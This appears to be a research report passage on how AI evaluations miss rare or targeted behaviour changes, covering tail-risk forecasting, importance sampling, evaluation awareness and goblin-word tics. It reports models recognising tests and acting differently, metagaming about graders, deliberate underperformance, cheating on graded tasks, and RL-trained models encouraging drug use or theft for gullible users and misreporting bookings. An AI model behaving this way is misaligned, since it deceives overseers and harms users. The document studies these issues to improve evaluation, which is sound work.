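The measured rate sets an upper limit on how common false flags can be. The grader used by Williams and colleagues labeled 4.6 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns as extremist, so at most about 4.6 per 100,000 turns were falsely flagged in that category. The limit is much higher for fabricated facts, which were measured at 322.3 per 100,000.

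Rechecking flagged turns to remove false flags takes fairly little work. In the invented example, a person or a stronger grader would have to check only 109 flagged turns in every 100,000. Rechecking doesn't recover the cases that the first grader missed, so the evaluator also needs a set of known cases to estimate how many that grader misses.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

Researchers have tried to estimate how often rare behavior occurs without collecting millions of answers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) covers small models and outputs too improbable to find by random sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to commercial models and broader kinds of behavior.

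Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to a particular query shows the behavior. A query can have an elicitation probability of 1% even if the model refused the one time an evaluator tried it. Elicitation probabilities can therefore reveal risk even when no answer in the test shows the behavior.

The forecast depends on the riskiest queries. The researchers define Q(n) as the threshold such that one query in n has a higher elicitation probability, so Q(100,000) is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst query among 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries can't measure that value directly, but it shows how the highest probabilities rise from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000.

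To extend the trend, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the scores of the riskiest queries often follow a simple pattern called a Gumbel tail. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back to a probability.

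In an invented example, the line gives the worst query in 100 a 0.1% chance of an unsafe answer and the worst in 1,000 a 1% chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds the same amount, 0.41, to the score. In real use, the forecast for the worst query is about 5% among 10,000 queries, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million, even though the riskiest query in the test almost always gets a safe answer.

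Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked most of the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions under different system prompts.

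The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 4.1 |

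The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better than the log-normal method, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Because 72% of its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by much more. It underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This difference is important in a safety test because an underestimate can lead developers to release a model they should have held back.

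Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which researchers can calculate without sampling. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half. The experiments on misaligned actions come closer to measuring the dispositions that RL can change, but they used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

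The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test may contain none of the queries most likely to trigger the behavior. Suppose one query in 50,000 nearly always triggers it. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including such a query, so the ten highest scores, and the line fitted to them, will probably reflect only ordinary queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries, however, would include about two of the rare ones.

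Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found large forecasting errors with real prompts. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error. RL could create similar conditions if it rewards a behavior in only one kind of conversation.

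Schwarzer and Niekum propose further training to make a model's worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, one of them a game where a model had to keep a password secret. But the training requires a score for the failure being forecast, so it offers little protection against an unknown side effect. It also changes the model, so the developer would have to repeat the other release tests.

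The original experiments used Claude models from 2024. The statistical argument doesn't depend on a particular model, but the accuracy figures may not apply to current models, especially those that reason at length or use tools.

### Making rare behavior more common in the test

Another approach is to alter the model so that it misbehaves often, then calculate how often the original would have done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling. They add a pattern to the model's internal activity that makes the behavior more likely, a technique called activation steering, and sample answers from the altered model. Each bad answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

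estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [original model's probability / altered model's probability]

The sum covers only the bad answers among k samples. Suppose the original model gives one particular bad answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives it with a probability of 1 in 5. In 500 samples, the altered model gives it about 100 times, and each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model, there would be a 95% chance that none contained the bad answer.

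Angell and colleagues also showed why testing a single answer per request can mislead. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The ranking of two models reversed once the researchers sampled more than 1,000 answers per request, so testing only a few answers can make the less safe model look safer.

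The importance sampling estimates matched those from ordinary counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, but the tests used only 20 leading questions for each because typical questions trigger these behaviors too rarely to check the estimates.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million. For a reworded version, it was 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts. The researchers did predict the worst risk among unseen requests, but the unseen set was only about twice as large as the set they started from, and it came from the same collection of rewrites.

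In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of method against rates counted in a much larger sample. They sampled one billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They defined 21 tasks with behaviors that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Because they knew the real rates, they could measure the error of each estimate.

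No method was both efficient and faithful to the original model's behavior. The best methods without training used prompts to encourage the behavior, and their estimates were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behavior reduced the error to a factor of about four, but took around four million runs of the model. Counting cases in four million ordinary samples would be more accurate. For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would contain about 40 cases, which gives a standard error of about 16%.

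Methods that use an altered model's answers to estimate how often the original misbehaves fail when the two misbehave in different ways. If the original usually swears in the middle of a plausible sentence and the altered model writes streams of insults, the altered model's answers are little help in estimating how often the original swears. The resulting estimates are mostly too low. Whether activation steering could produce a behavior often enough depended more on the behavior than on its rarity. It always succeeded for swearing and always failed for goblins. An evaluator therefore can't assume a method that works for harmful requests will also work for a quirk of style.

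The method by Reichherzer and colleagues is the closest to a release evaluation because it compares two versions of the same model. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code for comparing passwords or other secrets. With 2,000 samples from each version, they typically saw no insecure answers. They needed a few hundred thousand samples to show by direct counting that fine-tuning had made such answers rarer.

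Their alternative reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each next word. A full reversal gives back the old model, and going further in the same direction makes the insecure answers common. They count the insecure answers at that point, use the word probabilities to calculate how quickly the rate is changing, and extend the trend back to estimate the rate for both the old and fine-tuned models. With up to about 1,000 labeled answers, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, including some for rates near 1 in 100,000.

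This method could suit a developer, who has full access to both versions. However, the researchers tested it on behaviors that fine-tuning had made rarer, whereas a harmful side effect of RL becomes more common. Estimates that are off by a factor of three could also hide a doubling in how often a behavior occurs, unless the errors for the two versions cancel. Like importance sampling, the method estimates how often a known failure occurs on chosen prompts, so it can't replace a broad sample of conversations.

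Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied still rarer events, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, in models with only one to four layers. Some methods gave an estimate of exactly zero because they never found an input that triggered the output. Among the others, a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, and a less biased method usually did better when both kinds of error were penalized about equally.

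### The detection threshold in deployment simulation

All these methods require a known behavior to look for. Williams and colleagues also estimated how rare an unknown behavior could be before their automated audit would miss it. For a sample of roughly 700,000 turns, the threshold was 2.86 per 100,000 turns, or about 0.003%.

The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. At the threshold rate, the expected number of cases is 700,000 × 0.0000286, or about 20, and the actual number falls below ten only about 0.5% of the time. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior, so the chance that at least one would exceed the threshold rate but appear fewer than ten times was at most 5%.

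The sample of 700,000 came from real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The same calculation applies to a simulation before release, but a smaller simulation has a higher threshold. With 200,000 turns, about the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, the threshold is 10 per 100,000.

The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects every case. It has to link ten odd replies among 700,000 without a prior description of the pattern. If it detected only a quarter of the cases and still needed ten, the threshold would rise to about 11 per 100,000. The audit's one known success, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, involved a common behavior, so it doesn't show that the audit would find a behavior that appears only ten times.

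Even with perfect recall, a behavior below the threshold can occur many times in large-scale use. A rate of 2 per 100,000 turns would produce 20,000 cases in a billion turns. Whether that matters depends on the behavior. A developer might accept 20,000 needless requests for confirmation but not 20,000 replies that encourage a user's suicidal thoughts.

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is far too rare to detect reliably with a sample the size of the study's. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30 million conversations. Meeting the study's standard of ten cases requires about 200 million, more than 150 times as many as the study used. After deployment, a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

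Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehavior is more likely and then correcting for the bias, a form of importance sampling. That could lower the threshold for a failure when we know where it is likely to occur. But a failure at 1 in 10 million is 100 times rarer than the rarest behaviors in PosteriorBench, where low-compute methods already made large errors.

Evaluators can still search for such failures directly. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated techniques to draw out more than 1,300 patterns of surprising behavior. A search like this can show that a model is capable of a behavior, but not how often the behavior will occur. For the most severe failures, showing that the model is capable of them may be enough to delay a launch.

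### When rarity explains a missed shift

Rarity is a good explanation for why a normal test suite misses changes like the one in the mental health category. It also explains how a test of 1,000 prompts could miss calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

Small sample size is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in OpenAI's study. If that comparison includes all four releases, the rate was above the 322 per 100,000 measured for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary turns would then have had about a 96% chance of containing at least one case. More likely, the tests didn't use ordinary conversations with the browser tool, or nobody had a category for what the model was doing.

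GPT-4o's sycophancy doesn't seem to have been rare. Users noticed it within days, and OpenAI described the model as noticeably more sycophantic, which is a change in its general behavior. Complaints alone wouldn't establish a high rate, because a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 turns would still occur 10,000 times a day on a service with a billion daily turns.

If the share of sycophantic answers on a suitable set of prompts rises from 10% to 20%, an evaluator needs only about 200 prompts per version to detect the change with 80% power. OpenAI's existing tests did not include one for sycophancy, and adding more prompts to them would not have made up for that.

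## Tests that the model recognizes as tests

A larger sample makes a measured rate more precise, but the rate still describes only how the model behaves in the test. If the model acts differently when it recognizes a test, extra prompts won't correct the error.

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and measure it in several ways. They can show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning when nobody has asked. Or they can check whether the model acts differently because it thinks it is in a test. Only a difference in actions biases a result directly. The size of the bias follows from a simple average:

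measured rate = q × r_test + (1 − q) × r_real

Here q is the share of test runs in which the model believes it is being tested, r_test is its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and r_real is its rate when it believes the situation is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two versions of a model both misbehave 0.5% of the time when they believe they are being tested and 2% of the time otherwise. If the old version believes this in 20% of test runs and the new version in 80%, the measured rate falls from 1.7% to 0.8%, even though the model's behavior with users has not changed.

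### What GPT-5.2 recognized and what it wrote

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They collected transcripts from real conversations, from deployment simulation (which has a model continue real conversations), and from traditional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test. Other copies read the model's reasoning and looked for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", the broader category of any reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored.

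| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
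| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It was therefore largely detecting that a prompt looked like an exam, which does not necessarily affect the answer.

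Earlier models could also recognize tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers a study of nine models, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the models guessed "test" too often.

GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested far less often than it could identify tests. Even the 26.80% rate for scheming comes almost entirely from one large dataset about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.68%. The monitor found no mention of being tested in eight of the 15 scheming datasets. An average over a suite can hide which results are in doubt, so evaluators should report stated awareness separately for each test.

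Metagaming is harder to interpret because it may be part of doing the job properly, as when a programmer wonders whether hidden tests will check an edge case. On a scale from 0 to 100, the monitors rated metagaming's influence on GPT-5.2's decisions at an average of 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are based on a model's reading of transcripts, and they don't establish what GPT-5.2 would have done without metagaming.

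The figures for deployment simulation are encouraging, but they come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own past conversations. Before a release, the new model must continue another model's conversations, which might look less natural to it. Some evidence suggests that this matters little in chat. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it stated that it was in an evaluation in about 2.7 replies per 100,000, close to the 2.2 later measured in real use.

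### How reinforcement learning changes such reasoning

The clearest evidence of a link to RL comes from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during capability-focused RL, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training included no alignment tasks. In capability tests, stated awareness stayed at zero, but metagaming rose in both types of test. More recent RL runs at OpenAI have also increased metagaming.

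Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that RL may favor reasoning about the grader because a model that works out what the grader checks may score higher on many unrelated tasks. This is plausible, but they did not run a controlled experiment with different rewards. They did find evidence against a simpler explanation, that the model just reasoned at greater length. In a test that puts a model under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

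Behavior did not consistently improve or worsen as metagaming increased. In a test of power-seeking, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. The table compares the model late in this RL stage with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had undergone further training, including alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming, late RL → release | Misaligned actions, late RL → release |
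|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In a third test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

The researchers can't yet tell whether the model's apparent success on the log test means it learned to act well for the intended reasons or stopped writing its metagaming down. A fall in stated awareness from one version to the next is therefore ambiguous. Metagaming can be hard to find even when the model writes it down. During RL, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was grading or observing it. A search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed these words, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice them.

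Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than expected. Counts of how often models say they are being tested should therefore be read as lower limits on how often they recognize tests. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

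### Evidence that recognition changes results

Models sometimes act on what they think a test is for, which can make them look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations from anonymized records of OpenAI's Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

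The model's success depended more on what it inferred the test was for than on whether it recognized that it was being tested. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. That makes sense, because ignoring the warning would be right if it were an attacker's trick.

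These two success rates could differ for other reasons, since confusing warnings might cause both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose affect the result. The evidence for the gap is weaker, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

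A comparison between releases can mislead even if both versions recognize every test. Suppose the success rates stay at 61.3% when the model guesses the test's purpose correctly and 22.8% when it guesses wrong, but the new model guesses correctly in 70% of runs instead of 40%. The score then rises from 38% to 50%, with no change in how the model treats real warnings. This could explain part of GPT-6 Astra's large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test with warnings and restrictions. Still, models that scored better in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. Such a test may therefore remain useful for ranking models even if it gives a poor estimate of how often they fail.

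RL can also teach a model to behave differently when it sees signs that it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on the most flawed RL tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it also complied with requests it otherwise refused.

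An evaluator who ran only the ordinary alignment tests would have missed this shift, while running only the graded versions would have revealed it but might have led the evaluator to overestimate the danger in everyday conversations. Running each prompt with and without a mention of grading would reveal the difference and only double the number of runs.

### Making tests harder to recognize

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate cues in the task, such as a request to help change an AI model's values, from cues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool. If people make the same request in real use, a model may suspect a test there too, so the result can still carry over. This doesn't apply to the implausible tool reply, which has no counterpart in real use.

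Researchers built a more realistic version of Anthropic's Petri by copying the tools and system prompt of Claude Code. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model identified the simulated transcript in a pair only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But when the scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models judged them more test-like than real use. In those scenarios, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first and 12.7% when it didn't, compared with 36.3% and 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no sabotage, but they say that evaluation awareness complicates this result.

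Anthropic measures how realistic a test is by giving a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and recording how often it picks the test as the real one. At 50%, the judge could not tell the two apart. Giving Petri real system prompts, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in reward-hacking scenarios. This measure was steadier than the tested model's stated awareness of being tested, and it doesn't depend on what that model writes.

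OpenAI warns that a test environment that fooled one generation of models may be easy for the next to spot, and that inconsistent tool responses can give away even a simulation based on real tasks. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators therefore need to measure realism again for each new model, even if the test hasn't changed.

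### Whether recognition explains the known misses

There is no evidence that evaluation awareness hid any of the three shifts described earlier. OpenAI's release process for the April 2025 GPT-4o update had no sycophancy test, so there was no score to distort. The goblin references were visible in OpenAI's training records once someone counted the words. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in simulated conversations and on old public chats, so being tested did not suppress it there.

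Test recognition is a slightly more plausible explanation for the failed forecast of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. The model behaving better in simulations would produce this kind of underestimate. However, GPT-5.4 hardly ever mentioned an evaluation in those simulations, and Williams and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation involving the software they used to generate replies. The model could still have recognized the tests without writing that down.

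Test recognition is a greater threat to future alignment tests than to math tests, because a model that recognizes an alignment test may be able to work out which action it rewards, while recognizing a math exam doesn't help a model solve harder equations. Alignment tests also often depend on unusual, high-stakes situations, which makes them easier to recognize. Before relying on such a test for a launch decision, an evaluator can run it on both versions of the model with no stated purpose, with the correct purpose and with a wrong one. If the difference between the versions changes substantially with the stated purpose, the test is partly measuring how well each version guesses what the evaluator wants.

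## Averaging the scores and reading the answers

An evaluator with thousands of test answers usually reduces them to one rate per behavior. That rate averages over different kinds of users, settings and requests, and it can barely move while one of them changes a great deal:

overall rate = Σ (group's share of turns × group's rate)

Suppose a model flatters users in 1% of its replies, and RL raises this to 20% for a group that accounts for 1% of traffic. The overall rate rises to only 1.19% (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%). Detecting the change takes about 48,000 replies per model if they are sampled from all traffic, but only about 50 if they all come from the affected group.

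Opposite changes can also cancel out. If the rate rises from 1% to 3% for half the users and falls from 3% to 1% for the other half, the average stays at 2%, even though the model's behavior has changed for every user.

### How the goblins spread

The goblin habit was concentrated in this way. OpenAI first counted the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar and the company began investigating the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across both words a few times asked colleagues to include them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Understandably, OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, because a rare word that becomes almost three times as common is still rare.

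After the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, employees and users noticed many more mentions of creatures in responses. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that adds instructions about style to the system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore had 66.7/2.5 ≈ 26.7 times as many mentions as responses overall, and other responses had 33.3/97.5 ≈ 0.34 times as many. The rate in Nerdy responses was thus about 78 times the rate in other responses.

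OpenAI charted the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality. Mentions rose by 3,881% in Nerdy, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default personality, and fell in Efficient and Professional. An evaluator would have seen only a modest rise in a rare word by testing the default personality alone, and a decline by testing Professional alone.

The Nerdy instructions told the model to use playful language to undercut pretension, which explains part of the concentration. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the effect, and the reward audit described earlier showed that the reward signal for the Nerdy style usually favored the creature words.

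That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. In real use, however, mentions rose about 40-fold in Nerdy and only 1.6-fold in the default personality. Other parts of the training may have suppressed the habit outside Nerdy, but OpenAI's post doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

The tic could also spread through reused answers in the fine-tuning data, since a model that learns from examples containing a rewarded tic produces it more often. Besides goblins and gremlins, OpenAI identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

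OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and the overall rate of goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, the overall rate would have fallen by about two thirds without any change to the trained model. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate might have thought OpenAI had fixed the model.

GPT-5.5 provides better evidence that the habit had spread. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. OpenAI began training it before finding the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the data.

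At each stage, the investigation began when somebody noticed the words. OpenAI could have counted them at any time, but it added them to the list of words to check only after a researcher happened to spot them. Comparing the frequency of every word in the two models' answers wouldn't depend on chance. Checking 50,000 words at once, with a correspondingly stricter threshold for significance, takes only about four times as many replies as checking one.

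Asking a model directly about the habit is a poor substitute. In *goblin mode 24 hours later*, an outsider asked several models ten times each what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. In another test, with single-word answers beginning with "g", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never, the reverse of the trend in real use.

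### Training that targets a few users

RL can also confine a seriously harmful behavior to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist to users who described temptations such as gambling, drugs or theft. In others, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised users who were considering a risky activity, or answered political questions.

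In each round of training, a second model rated the replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both sets, and repeated the process with the updated model. When every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded approval, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence and theft, even though it had already been safety-trained.

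The researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. Even if it had encouraged every gameable user and nobody else, only 2% of its replies overall would have been harmful.

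The model could also use cues other than gullibility. In one follow-up, half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another follow-up, the opening messages gave no clue to the type of user, so the model had to infer it during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

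The researchers ran the trained models on two public sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. A summary post with the same title, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describes how the scores changed.

| Training setting | Change in sycophancy and toxicity scores |
|---|---|
| Therapy or political questions, all users gameable | Rose slightly |
| Therapy, few users gameable | None |
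| Booking, all users gameable | None |
| Advice on risky activities, all users gameable | Sycophancy fell as harmful behavior rose |
| Therapy, with safety examples added to training | Fell considerably, although harmful behavior remained |

One of these tests used 1,070 quiz questions in four versions each, another used 210 pieces of work in five versions, and the toxicity test used 400 unfinished sentences with 25 completions each. More prompts of the same kind would not have helped, because the prompts lacked the cues that set off the behavior. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers guessed that adding a gameable user's character traits to every prompt would produce much worse scores. An evaluator could easily try this.

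Attempts to fix the problem sometimes changed only the behavior that the tests could detect. In some runs, safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but they improved the benchmark scores while only slightly reducing the harm in therapy conversations. In the booking setting, the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model then stopped lying about successful bookings but tried to talk users out of booking instead. A test that counted only false claims would have scored this change as a success.

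Because the researchers set the reward and varied the share of gameable users, this controlled experiment is good evidence that RL can produce a targeted shift that ordinary benchmarks miss. It is much weaker evidence of how often commercial training does so. The largest model the researchers tested was Gemma 2 27B, they chose settings where they expected trouble, and they had no real users.

Simulated users may also exaggerate the incentive to flatter. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, and increasingly so as the conversation went on, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already argued that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. That is plausible, but a developer's other rewards might still outweigh the rewards from those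 users.

### When the model can't tell users apart

A later experiment reproduced the targeting, but only when the model could see what each user wanted. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users and used the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied only the share of these validation-seekers, from 0% to 50%. They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half the posters to be at fault.

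When each user's goal was stated in words during training, the model learned to favor validation-seekers. It cleared them of blame at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and cleared other at-fault posters less often than before training. When the goals were hidden, the model became more lenient with everyone. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the share of at-fault posters it cleared by 3 to 4 percentage points. With no validation-seekers in training, it cleared 34–36% of at-fault posters, compared with 34% before training.

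Asking for honesty gave users almost no protection. The share of at-fault posters the model cleared rose by 11 points among those who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who did not.

To find out whether the model had lost the ability to recognize fault, Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone distinguishes two cases from how readily they say yes:

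discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of faultless posters the model clears, and F is the share of at-fault posters it clears. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Before training, H was 61% and F was 34%, which gives d′ ≈ 0.69 and c ≈ 0.07. If H rose to 75.5% and F to 50%, d′ would still be 0.69, but c would fall to about −0.35. The model would distinguish the two groups as well as before but clear more people in both. The experiment produced this pattern, so the training changed the model's disposition to clear people without changing its ability to distinguish the groups.

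Standard benchmarks also missed this shift, because they measured something else. On a public sycophancy test, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, even though the share of at-fault posters they cleared rose by 6 to 25 points. One benchmark counted most warm replies as validation even when they also named the poster's fault, so it could not distinguish kindness from undeserved approval. Averaging over users can't explain the miss, because the change reached all of them.

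These results also come from small models and simulated users. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, became more lenient too, but in one of its runs leniency rose by 6 points without any validation-seekers. Zhang and colleagues also took six published models that other groups had trained for empathy and compared each with the model it started from. Five were more likely to clear at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Those comparisons are weaker evidence, because the models differed in training data and method as well as in reward.

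### Choosing which groups to compare

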